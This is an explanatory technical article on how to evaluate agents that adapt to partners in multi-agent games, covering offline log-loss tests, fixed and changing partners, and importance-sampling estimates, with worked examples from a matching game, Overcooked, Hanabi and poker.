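# Testing agents that adapt to other agents: recorded play, fixed partners and changing partners

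## The players, the partners and the three tests

An adaptive agent is a computer program that changes how it plays a game according to who it is playing with. Researchers want such agents to work with unfamiliar partners. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, gives the examples of an assistant paired with people it has never met and a warehouse where robots from different manufacturers work side by side. Testing an adaptive agent is difficult because its score also depends on the other players. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) distinguished three kinds of test. Offline evaluation scores the agent on records of past games. Static evaluation puts it into new games with partners whose strategy is fixed, and online evaluation puts it into new games with partners that change, including human players.

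### Games and policies

A multi-agent game consists of states, actions and rewards. At each step every player picks an action, and these actions together form a joint action. The joint action determines each player's reward and the next state, sometimes with an element of chance in the next state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls this a stochastic game or Markov game. A game with only one state, where the players face the same choice over and over, is a repeated game.

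A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. In many games a player sees only part of the state, and then a good policy has to read the history of what the player has seen and done. The player under test is the ego agent. Every other player is a partner, and the word covers opponents as well as teammates. (Hernandez-Leal and colleagues do the reverse and call everyone an opponent, cooperative or not.)

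Much of the research uses the same three games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup, plate it and serve it, and each soup earns both of them a reward of 20. A cook has six actions (moving in four directions, staying put, and interacting with whatever it faces). The kitchen layouts differ in how much the cooks must keep out of each other's way or divide the work.

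Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint about someone else's cards, discards a card to regain a token, or plays a card. The team scores one point for every stacked card, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses three lives through wrong plays.

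In Level-Based Foraging, players walk around a grid collecting food, and every player and every food has a level. Players standing next to a food can load it only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. In the original version, from *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015), a player who helps load a food receives the food's level as payoff and loses 0.01 on any step when it doesn't. In the later version, from *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the loaders split the reward in proportion to their levels, and the rewards in a completed game total one point.

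### Why a score belongs to a pairing

$J(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average total reward when the ego agent follows policy $\pi$ and its partner follows policy $\sigma$. Changing $\sigma$ can change this average even if $\pi$ stays the same.

An agent's score can fall sharply when its partner changes. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents with two learning algorithms. The best agents from the two algorithms averaged 20.6 and 22.7 points out of 25 in two-player games with copies of themselves. Teams of agents from separate training runs scored barely more than zero, because each agent had learned to use hints in a way that only its own training partners understood.

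Results in Overcooked are more mixed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on each of five layouts and then paired them with one another (cross-play). The agents averaged 163 with themselves and 59 with each other on Counter Circuit, and 214 and 96 on Coordination Ring. On Asymmetric Advantages they averaged 278 either way. When the researchers started training games from a wide mix of positions, including ones that mismatched pairs had reached, the cross-play score on Counter Circuit rose to 140. Much of the gap therefore had little to do with reading the partner, and a low score with a stranger may only mean that the stranger led the agent into a position it had never seen.

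Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why a partner's mistakes matter so much in cooperation. In both, a program plans on the assumption that the human will play perfectly, but the human doesn't. The program earns a reward of 7 instead of the predicted 3 in the competitive game, but only 1 instead of the predicted 8 in the cooperative game.

Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are a partial exception. Bard and colleagues point out that an equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so a single figure for the policy is meaningful. But that figure is only a minimum, and how much the agent wins from a weak player still depends on how that player plays.

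Researchers who want one number per agent average its results over a list of partners. *JaxAHT* divides the agent's score with each teammate by the estimated score of the best response, the policy that scores highest with that teammate, and averages these fractions over a set of teammates that the agent did not meet in training. The choice of partners affects the result a good deal, since the best response to one partner may do badly with another.

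### The problem of adaptation

Shih and colleagues set the problem up like this. Each partner has a strategy, $\phi$, from some fixed population of strategies, and the ego agent never sees $\phi$ directly. For training it has records of joint play by many partners. Each partner in the records plays alongside an expert who has already worked out that partner's strategy from earlier games and responds well to it. The agent has no access to the game's rewards or its inner workings. Then a new partner turns up. The ego agent has to infer the newcomer's strategy from its actions and respond as an expert would have responded. In symbols, the policy they aim for is

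$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \int \pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s, \phi)\; p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

where $D$ is the record of the new partner's actions and $p(\phi \mid D)$ is the probability of each strategy given that record.

Suppose a cook either always fetches onions or always fetches plates, and an expert always takes the other job. If the evidence so far makes it 80 per cent likely that the cook fetches onions, an ego agent following the formula fetches plates with probability 0.8 and onions with probability 0.2. An agent trying to get the highest score would fetch plates every time, provided the two possible mistakes were equally bad, so an agent that imitates experts well is not necessarily a good player.

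Shih and colleagues' own agent is a neural network in two parts, one for the state of the game and one for the partner's strategy. When a new partner arrives, they freeze the first part and refit only the second to the partner's moves. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead give the ego agent a list of candidate behaviours, called types, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types that make the observed moves likely. It then plans for the highest expected payoff. This planning requires a model of the game, which Shih and colleagues' agent does not have.

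Inference of this kind is simplest when the partner's strategy doesn't change. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies probabilities together, so a type that gave zero probability to even one observed move stays at zero, even if the partner later switches to exactly that type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy noticed this problem and replaced the product with a weighted sum that can favour recent moves.

### The three tests

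Offline evaluation tests the agent on recorded games that it did not train on, without having it play. The tester splits each record into the partner's actions and the expert's. The agent receives the partner's actions and assigns a probability to every possible action in each recorded state. Its score is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability it gave to the actions the expert took, so lower is better. Shih and colleagues use this loss as a stand-in for reward. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require a working copy of the game. But it measures how closely the agent matches the expert, so it penalizes the agent for favoring a different move that would have worked just as well.

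Static evaluation requires a game that the tester can run, pairing the ego agent with partners whose strategies are fixed and adding up the reward. Sometimes the partners already exist as programs. Otherwise the tester makes them by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict the actions in recorded games. Shih and colleagues had to do this for Overcooked because they had human games but no human policies. They found that the clones play poorly in positions the records don't cover, which an unfamiliar ego agent soon reaches.

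Online evaluation does not require the partner's policy to stay fixed. The policy may change during the test and may not correspond to any single $\phi$, so the ego agent has to keep refitting as new games come in. Human players are the main case, because a person's play responds to what the ego agent does. Shih and colleagues had 50 people play Overcooked with five adaptive agents, two games with each, and compared the scores before and after each agent adapted to the person. They consider online evaluation more meaningful than the other two tests, but also more tedious.

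The names for these tests are not standard. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of tests for language-model agents, pairs "static" with "offline" and "dynamic" with "online". In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition in which language models play strategy games against each other, "offline" describes new games against a frozen pool of earlier entrants, which is static evaluation in Shih and colleagues' sense. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest criterion. A test is static if its test distribution does not depend on the policy under test, and dynamic if it does, because the other players update their policies in response.

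### Four kinds of partner

The labels "fixed" and "changing" are too coarse to describe how partners behave. A stationary partner is one whose action probabilities in a given game state stay the same throughout the test, but it can still respond to the ego agent. One of the scripted foragers in *JaxAHT*, nicknamed "Entitled", picks two squares next to a food and waits until its teammate stands on one of them before it heads for the other. Once it has picked its squares, it is stationary, because the teammate's position is part of the game state and the forager always responds the same way to the same state.

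A reactive partner also has a fixed rule, but the rule depends on the history of play, $\sigma(a \mid h)$, so the partner can respond differently to the same state depending on how the game got there. A famous example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so its behaviour changes one round after the other player's does, even though its rule stays the same.

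A neural network can also respond to its partner while frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer update. If the network has a memory, its input still includes the earlier moves, so it can play differently with a cooperative ego agent than with a selfish one. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, has no learned parameters. It tracks what past hints have revealed about each card and draws conclusions by assuming that its teammates also follow SmartBot's rules. Bard and colleagues report that with other teammates, it can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible value.

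Tests with a reactive partner fit the static/online division least well. Strictly, such a test is static, because the partner's strategy is fixed. To the ego agent, however, it looks much more like an online test, because the partner's behaviour changes in response to the ego agent's moves.

A drifting partner changes its rule over time, whatever the ego agent does. In *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026), an ego agent plays 1,000 rounds with three opponents that switch type every 200 rounds, with some additional random switches. The ego agent can notice the switches but cannot cause or prevent them.

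A learning partner updates its rule from the games it plays with the ego agent, so the ego agent's moves affect how its partner learns to play. The usual measure of regret, the shortfall against the best fixed strategy, then splits into two versions that can disagree. Learning is less distinct from reacting than it looks. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define a strategy over the entire history, so in their model a learning algorithm is one more fixed type, a program that turns a long history into a move. In practice, the useful distinction is that a learning partner carries its changes into the next game, while a reactive partner starts afresh.

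Hernandez-Leal and colleagues instead classify partners by how fast they change (not at all, slowly or abruptly), regardless of whether the ego agent caused the change. They also call tit-for-tat stationary because its rule does not depend on time, which is defensible if the previous round counts as part of the state. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did this to help some of their comparison programs, using the last joint action as the state in a game that otherwise has none. Whether a partner is stationary or reactive therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the state.

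One test can mix several kinds of partner. In a three-player foraging experiment, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used both scripted and learning partners, and each had a 20 per cent chance of being "defective", meaning it changed type at random every 10 to 30 steps. Such mixtures are realistic, but an average score can hide how an agent does with each kind of partner. The agent in *ConventionPlay* (2026) probes whether its partner will move to a more valuable convention before committing to one. Where some conventions were worth more than others, it scored 10 to 50 per cent above the comparison agents when partners adapted, but up to 5 per cent below them when partners did not. A test that used only partners that stuck to one convention would have ranked it level or last.

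### A matching game

A game small enough to work through by hand makes this easier to follow. Two players choose left or right at the same time for 10 rounds, and score 1 point for each round in which their choices match. After every round, each player sees what the other chose. The game has no state beyond these choices, so the history is a list of past moves.

There are two ego agents. The fixed agent always plays left. The following agent opens with left and from then on repeats whatever its partner chose in the previous round. It has no parameters and learns nothing, but it does adapt. Each of them can meet five partners:

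| Partner | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Always-left | Plays left in every round | Stationary |
| Always-right | Plays right in every round | Stationary |
| Coin-flipping | Plays left or right with equal probability in every round | Stationary |
| Switching | Plays left in rounds 1 to 5 and right in rounds 6 to 10 | Drifting |
| Copying | Opens with right, then repeats the ego agent's previous choice | Reactive |

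The coin-flipping partner is stationary because its move probabilities stay fixed, even though its moves vary. The switching partner changes in round 6 whatever the ego agent does, because its rule depends only on the round number. The copying partner and the following agent have the same rule apart from the opening move, and each responds to the other's last move. None of the five is a learning partner, because each starts every 10-round game with the same rule.

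## Comparing an agent's choices with recorded joint play

In an offline test, each step of the record contains the state $s_i$, the partner's action $a_i^p$ and the expert's action $a_i^e$. The agent adapts in its usual way to $\tilde D$, which contains only the states and the partner's actions. The tester hides the expert's actions until scoring.

The tester then takes the agent through the recorded states one by one and notes the probability it gives to the action that the expert took in each. The agent's own preference has no effect on what comes next, because the next state is always the next one in the record. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, who set a test of this sort for Hanabi, call it "teacher-forced". Over $k$ steps, the cross-entropy loss is

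$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(a_i^e \mid s_i, \tilde D)$$

with natural logarithms. An agent that gave probability 1 to every recorded action would have a loss of 0. One that guessed evenly among the six actions in Overcooked would have a loss of 1.79, and one that gave zero probability to even a single recorded action would have an infinite loss.

### Why the test uses log-probabilities

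Shih and colleagues start from the aim of bringing the agent's action probabilities as close as possible to the expert's. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In a single state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_E(a)\log \pi_E(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_E(a)\log \pi(a)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ is the agent's. The first sum depends only on the expert, so nothing the agent does can change it. Making the divergence as small as possible therefore means making the second sum as large as possible, and that sum is the average log-probability that the agent gives to the expert's actions. The tester doesn't know $\pi_E$, but the recorded actions are samples from it, so the average over the record is an estimate of the sum. Reversing its sign gives $L$.

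The first sum is the negative of the expert's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the expert's moves are. Even a perfect copy of the expert has an expected loss equal to that entropy. The best achievable loss is about 0.69 if the expert chooses between two moves with equal probability, and 0 if the expert always makes the same move. A loss of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparisons make sense only between agents tested on the same record.

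The formula also gives the agent all of the partner's recorded actions, including those that came after the move it is predicting. This fits the assumption that the expert already knew the partner well, but an agent in a live game starts without that information.

### What Shih and colleagues found

In Shih and colleagues' two-part agent, one network represents the partner as a short list of numbers, and the other turns the state into a table with a column for every action. Multiplying the two gives a score for each action, which the agent converts into a probability. The same table-producing network predicts both players' moves, because the state includes the player's role. When the agent adjusts the list to assign the partner's moves a higher probability, its predictions for the expert change too, and the offline test checks whether those predictions improve. Keeping the list short (a "low-rank"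 model) means assuming that partners differ in only a few ways. The researchers compared this agent with four others without this restriction.

Their simplest game was a bandit task, a set of separate one-step choices. There were 1,000 situations with ten actions each, and about three of the ten paid off. Two players scored a point if they chose the same paying action. The researchers trained 16 partners for training and 4 for testing, using one learning algorithm with different random seeds. The expert's correct action was the same as the partner's, so the test measured how well an agent predicted the partner's action. The low-rank agent had the lowest loss. The setting favoured it, because the 16 training partners differed in only a few ways. A model with four numbers per partner fitted their policies far better than one with three (a log-loss of 22.09 against 37.90), and adding more numbers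 barely helped.

The Hanabi test used a small version of the game with four players, one colour and two cards per hand, and treated the other three players as one joint partner. The low-rank agent had the lowest loss after 1,000 steps of the new partners' play. The Overcooked test used records of human play across five kitchen layouts, with 39 pairs for training, 37 for testing and about 1,000 time steps per pair. The low-rank agent again did well.

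The Overcooked result is harder to interpret than the other two. Shih and colleagues labelled one player in each pair the expert and the other the partner, but both were ordinary participants, and the "expert" may not have worked out the other's habits. A low loss on these records means that the agent could predict how one person plays alongside another, but not necessarily that it had learned to respond well.

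### A lower loss and a lower score

Suppose that the partner and the recorded expert both play left in every round of the 10-round matching game. A "steady" agent gives left a probability of 0.6 in every round. An "erratic" agent gives left a probability of 0.99 in nine rounds and 0.001 in the remaining one.

The steady agent's loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. The erratic agent's loss is $(9 \times 0.01 + 6.91)/10 \approx 0.70$, nearly all of it from the single bad round. If both agents draw their moves at random from these probabilities, the steady agent can expect 6 points and the erratic agent about 8.9, so the offline test ranks them in the wrong order.

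| Agent | Loss | Expected points, drawing moves at random | Points, always playing the likelier move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.51 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Erratic | 0.70 | 8.9 | 9 |

The last column shows the results when both agents always play the move they consider more likely. The steady agent then gets every round right and the erratic agent misses one, so the ranking by loss is correct after all. Testers need to say how an agent turns its probabilities into moves, because the results depend on this and the loss doesn't measure it.

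Even in the random-draw case, the loss sets a lower bound on an agent's expected score. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so in this game an agent with loss $L$ has an expected score of at least $10e^{-L}$ points. For the steady agent this bound is 6 points, exactly its expected score. For the erratic agent it is about 5, far below its expected score of 8.9. A low loss is therefore good evidence of a high expected score in this game, but an agent with a high loss may still score well, because the loss may come from one terrible prediction among many good ones.

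This guarantee depends on the game being simple. The partner ignores the agent, each round has only one right answer, and a mistake in one round does not affect the next. Most games lack at least one of these features.

### Good moves that the expert didn't make

The penalty that the loss puts on equally good moves matters most in games that often offer several of them. Dizdarević and colleagues built human-like Hanabi programs from a collection of about 100,000 two-player games, and these programs' likeliest move was the recorded one only 63 per cent of the time. The recorded move was among their two likeliest moves 82 per cent of the time, and among their four likeliest 95 per cent of the time. The researchers reported these wider measures because several human-like moves are often available in Hanabi. (On their leaderboard, which scores agents both ways, the order by loss and the order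 by game score differ a good deal.)

The loss also doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters. In Hanabi, a wrong play that uses up the last life reduces the whole score to zero, but it is only one of about sixty steps in the record. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, tried to account for payoffs. They had a language model watch two strategies play rock-paper-scissors and forecast how often each would win, then measured the squared gap between the forecast and true average payoffs as well as the cross-entropy. This is a sensible addition, but it requires the true payoffs, and an offline test is most useful when the tester has only the records.

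### Mistakes that lead somewhere new

When an agent is tested on recorded play, a wrong prediction adds to the loss only at that step, because the next prediction starts from the next state in the expert's record. In a live game, a wrong move changes the state and may put the agent in a position it has seen less often, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, set out how bad this can get. Their measure of error, $\epsilon$, is the total absolute difference between the copy's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Rewards at each later step count for a fraction $\gamma$ of those at the step before. If every one of $n$ players is an imperfect copy, a player's total reward can fall short of the expert's by up to

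$$\frac{n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With two players and $\gamma = 0.99$, a game is effectively about 100 steps long. An error of 0.001 then allows a shortfall of up to 20, out of a possible 200. At an error of 0.01 the formula gives 200, so it guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and the shortfall is smaller in many games, but a small error at each step can add up to a large shortfall over a long game.

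A copy can match recorded play exactly and still fail in states outside the records. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a learned coordinator recommends moves to all the players and matches the expert coordinator in every recorded state. If one player ignores a recommendation, the game reaches a state that isn't in the records. The expert would have known what to recommend there, but the learned coordinator has had no examples to learn from. The resulting gap in regret (how much a player can gain by ignoring the recommendations) grows in proportion to the length of the game. Unlimited further recordings of players who always follow the recommendations wouldn't help.

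Bergerault and colleagues identify two conditions that remove the problem. An exact copy is safe if the expert's play reaches every state in the game. A nearly exact copy is also fairly safe if each expert's move is the best one regardless of what the others do. Neither condition fits games in which adaptation matters. A record of two people cooking covers few of the possible states of the kitchen, and an agent would not need to adapt if its best move didn't depend on its partner.

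### A partner who was answering someone else

The partner's recorded moves may have been responses to the recorded expert. Suppose that in a record of the matching game, the copying partner, which opens with right, played with someone who always chose left. The partner's moves are right once and then left nine times, so from the second round on they are identical to the always-left partner's. An agent that adapts to this record will probably conclude that the partner prefers left, although the partner would have copied whatever the other player chose.

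In this test, an agent that gives left a probability of 0.99 in every round has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives right that probability has a loss of 4.61. In live play with the copying partner, the first would score about 8.8 points on average and the second about 9.8, because the second also matches the partner's opening move. The recorded player didn't play perfectly, since it failed to match the partner in the first round. But a tester who has only the record cannot tell that a different choice would have changed the partner's later moves.

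This problem is milder when the partner is stationary. The partner still reacts to the current state, so the agent can lead the game into states that were never recorded, but the partner's rule for each recorded state stays valid. A learning partner makes the problem worse, because the record shows only what the partner learned from the player it was recorded with.

### What the test is still good for

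Robotics studies provide some of the clearest measurements of how well offline scores predict live performance. These studies involve no partner, so any failure comes from the agent's own path through the task.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several types of controller to make a robot arm pick up a ball, using between 12 and 200 human demonstrations. He compared their errors on 25 unseen demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. Among controllers trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error went with worse performance. The controller with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

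That reversal arose partly because Cowling measured the error over different lengths of time for different controllers. But SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were measured over the same length of time and had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), and they succeeded in 38 and 73 per cent of attempts respectively. Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its resting position. The demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the human demonstrator always moved. Similarly, recorded play could fail to reveal that an agent gets stuck when two cooks block each other in a corridor, if none of the recorded pairs ever got stuck.

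Within one type of controller in Cowling's study, lower error went with more success. But the error was no more informative than the number of training demonstrations, and it didn't predict which of the controllers trained on the same demonstrations would do better. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robot chess, reports a case where the loss was misleading. With 100 demonstrations, the version with the lowest loss on unseen data came early in training and never succeeded. The loss then more than doubled, while the success rate rose to 10 per cent.

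*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Loss on unseen data did not predict a robot's real-world success, but the error in its chosen actions did. The researchers used such offline measures to settle many small design decisions and saved real-world trials for the major comparisons. This difference is partly specific to these robots, whose training loss often measures how well a network repairs a deliberately corrupted recording. It is still a reason to look at the moves an agent would make as well as its probabilities.

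For adaptive agents, the offline test is a reasonable first screen. It can catch an agent that has learned nothing, and it takes very little compute to run on every version of a program. Its most useful result may be the change in loss as the agent sees more of a partner's moves, which Shih and colleagues plotted for Hanabi. A tester can also let the agent adapt to the wrong partner's moves. If the loss is just as low, the agent is predicting a typical expert and not adapting to the partner.

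### Predicting the partner instead of the expert

Researchers who test language models often ask the model to predict its partner's next move, without comparing the model's own move with an expert's. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this can be very misleading about whether a model adapts. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. Eight models predicted the partner's move correctly 92 to 97 per cent of the time but played much worse. LLaMA-2 70B predicted 96.8 per cent of moves but fell short of perfect play by 0.97 points per round, about the same as random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05.

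Scoring the expert's move, as Shih and colleagues do, would have exposed this. The expert plays paper against a partner who always plays rock. A model that chooses each move equally often gives paper a probability of one third, so its loss is 1.10, the same as random guessing.

Riemer and colleagues also found the reverse, a model that played well but predicted its partner's moves poorly. Against the same kind of unchanging partner, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell only 0.07 points per round short of perfect play, although it predicted just 64 per cent of the partner's moves. Against a partner that copied the model's previous move, the shortfall rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for a simple table-based learning program. A tester who had used only the unchanging partner would have thought the model adapted very well.

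Most of those models are old, but later work finds a similar gap in newer ones. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in two-action games against opponents with fixed action probabilities. They trained a simple classifier to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. Playing the best response to that estimate would have raised the model's payoff in about 95 per cent of games. The models' failure to act on the estimate is more striking because a fixed strategy is easy to estimate, since doing so comes close to counting past moves.

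The gap between answering questions about partners and completing tasks with them can look larger than it is when researchers pick tasks that models already fail. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a simulated house where each agent knows different things and can send only a few messages. The researchers generated its hard set largely from tasks that earlier models had failed. On that set, seven models averaged 45 per cent on questions about what their partners knew, but none completed any task in all three of its attempts. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro did better on the tasks than on the questions, completing 39 per cent of its attempts and answering 28 per cent of the questions correctly.

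There is also some evidence that a model's view of its partner can guide its play. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a language model through its written reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who always cooperates. In the round the paper shows, the model's estimate of the opponent's type settles on the correct answer, and then its probability of defecting rises sharply. This is one round of one game, and the opponent's strategy never changes.

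In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner. Without this prediction task in training, the agent scored lower with separately trained partners. With it, the agent predicted the movements of AI partners far better than chance throughout a game. Zhang and colleagues judged how well the agent played from new games, including games with 73 people, and used its predictions to help explain those scores.

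## Estimating an agent's score from games it did not play

If the records include the points scored in each game, a tester can estimate the score the ego agent would have had, in addition to scoring it by log-likelihood. The tester gives more weight to games in which the recorded player made the moves the ego agent would have made, and less to the others. Researchers call this kind of estimate off-policy estimation and the reweighting importance sampling. The recorded player can be bad at the game, as long as they tried enough different moves.

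### The importance weight

Let $\mu$ be the recorded player's policy (the logging policy) and $\pi$ the ego agent's. At step $t$ the player chooses $a_t$ and the partner chooses $b_t$, and $h_t$ is everything that happened before they chose. The probability that a game $\tau$ of $T$ steps unfolds as it did in the record is

$$P_\mu(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t \mid h_t)\,\sigma(b_t \mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t)$$

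With the ego agent in the recorded player's seat, the only change is that $\pi$ replaces $\mu$. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the importance weight:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The partner's probabilities appear in both and cancel, and so do the rules of the game. If the tester multiplies each game's total reward $G(\tau)$ by its weight, the average over the record is on target, because

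$$\sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = J(\pi,\sigma)$$

The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the partner decides, only that it follows the same rule $\sigma(b \mid h)$ in the record and in use, as a reactive partner does. In principle, this solves the problem that the recorded partner was answering someone else, because a game counts only to the extent that the ego agent would have given the partner the same moves to answer as the recorded player did.

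A common refinement weights the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step, because later moves can't affect a reward the players have already received. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this per-decision importance sampling.

### The matching game again

Suppose the record contains many 10-round matching games between the copying partner and a player who flips a coin for every move. The tester wants to know how the fixed agent, which always plays left, would score with this partner. The true score is 9, because the partner opens with right and then copies left nine times.

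The fixed agent plays left with probability 1 and the coin-flipper with probability 1/2, so every recorded left has a ratio of 2 and every recorded right has a ratio of 0. Multiplying each round's point by that round's ratio alone gives 4.5 points on average, half the true score. This corrects for the agent's current move, but the partner is still responding to the coin-flipper's previous move. In round 1 the partner plays right, so the only possible match is on right, which has a ratio of 0. In each of the nine later rounds the partner repeats the recorded player's previous move, so a match on left requires two lefts in a row. That happens a quarter of the time, and with a weight of 2 it adds 0.5 points per round on average.

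Multiplying the ratios of the current and previous rounds fixes this. Two lefts in a row now have a weight of 4, so each of the nine rounds adds 1 point on average, and the estimate is 9. Weights that cover more rounds are also correct on average, but they vary much more from game to game:

| Rounds in the weight | Average estimate | Largest weight | Standard deviation of one game's estimate | Games needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
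|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 4.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 43 (around the wrong answer) |
| Current and previous | 9 | 4 | 6.6 | 172 |
| All rounds so far | 9 | 1,024 | 77 | about 24,000 |
| All ten rounds | 9 | 1,024 | 288 | about 330,000 |

The last row counts only games in which the coin came up left ten times running, which happens in one game in 1,024. Each such game adds 9,216 points to the total. With 1,000 recorded games, there is a 38 per cent chance that none of them is such a game, and then the estimate is zero.

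The two-round weight works for the fixed agent only because that agent ignores the history. The following agent and the copying partner each repeat the other's last move, so they keep swapping left and right and never score. The one-round weight again gives 4.5, so it cannot distinguish an agent that scores 9 from one that scores 0. The two-round weight gives 4. Only a weight that covers the whole history gives 0, because each of the agent's moves depends on the partner's last move, which depended on the agent's move before that, and so on back to round 1. Adaptive agents are therefore the hardest to assess in this way, even when the partner has a very short memory.

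Testers who work with real records often settle for short weights anyway. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) used a year of Chess.com records, covering 1.5 billion puzzle attempts, to train a program that picks puzzles for each player. Using one-step importance sampling, the paper estimated that the program served beginners much better than the site's own system. A one-step weight corrects for the choice of one puzzle, but not for how the old system had already shaped the player's habits and rating. That may be good enough when each choice matters little, but the same shortcut gave 4.5 instead of 9 in the earlier example.

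### Getting more out of each recorded game

Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008), in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, found a way to shrink the weights in poker. They recorded a million hands of two-player Texas Hold'em between the programs S2298 and PsOpti4, and used those hands to estimate how a third program, CFR8, would have done against PsOpti4. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750 and a strong player hopes to win more than 50.

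Over a match of 1,000 hands, ordinary importance sampling had a typical error of 1,988, which was too large to be useful. The best estimator that Bowling and colleagues built had a typical error of 80. When they averaged S2298's winnings over 1,000 hands that it had actually played, the error was 161. They could therefore estimate CFR8's score from another program's hands more accurately than they could estimate S2298's score by averaging its own results.

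Most of the gain came from the players' cards being hidden. PsOpti4 couldn't see its opponent's two cards, so its bets would have been just as likely whatever those cards were. One recorded hand is therefore evidence about every pair of cards the player might have held. For each possible pair, the tester divides the new program's probability of making the recorded bets by the recorded program's probability of making them, summed over all possible pairs. That sum is rarely tiny, so the weights rarely become very large. The researchers also counted the hands that the player could have ended earlier by folding, since a fold ends the game without a reply from the opponent, and they replaced the raw winnings with a figure that removes some of the luck of the deal.

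These additions depend on hidden cards and on moves that end the game. The matching game has neither, and in Overcooked both cooks see the whole kitchen. Even in poker, players often keep losing cards hidden, which can bias the estimates. When Bowling and colleagues removed the cards of an opponent who folded, the lowest error for CFR8 rose from 80 to 162.

### When the partner's probabilities don't cancel

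The method fails if the partner learns across games, because the partner's rule in the fifth game then depends on how the recorded player behaved in the first four. A tester can fix this by treating the whole series as one long game whose history includes the earlier games. But five 10-round matching games against the coin-flipper would then need weights of up to $2^{50}$, about a million billion, and a series with one partner would provide only one sample.

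The probabilities also fail to cancel if the partner knows something about the ego agent's policy beyond the moves it has seen. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the example of a bank that tells rejected loan applicants which changes would raise their chance of approval. Applicants then decide whether the changes are worth the effort. A new lending policy would lead to different advice, so applicants would change in different ways even if everything else about them stayed the same. To solve this, Vo and colleagues estimate from the records how much the changes cost different people, then predict how applicants would respond to the new policy. Their method requires a record of each applicant before and after the changes, and the right assumptions about how costs vary (they assume that a person's sensitivity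 to cost follows a log-normal distribution). In games, the closest case is a human partner who has heard what a program is like before playing with it.

### Unknown probabilities and missing moves

To divide by the logging policy's probabilities, the tester has to know them. A program can store the probability of each move as it plays, but a person can't report these probabilities. The tester then has to estimate them from the record, and small errors multiply with each move. If the coin-flipper's true probability of playing left is 0.5 and the tester's estimate is 0.45, the weight on a game of ten lefts is nearly three times too large.

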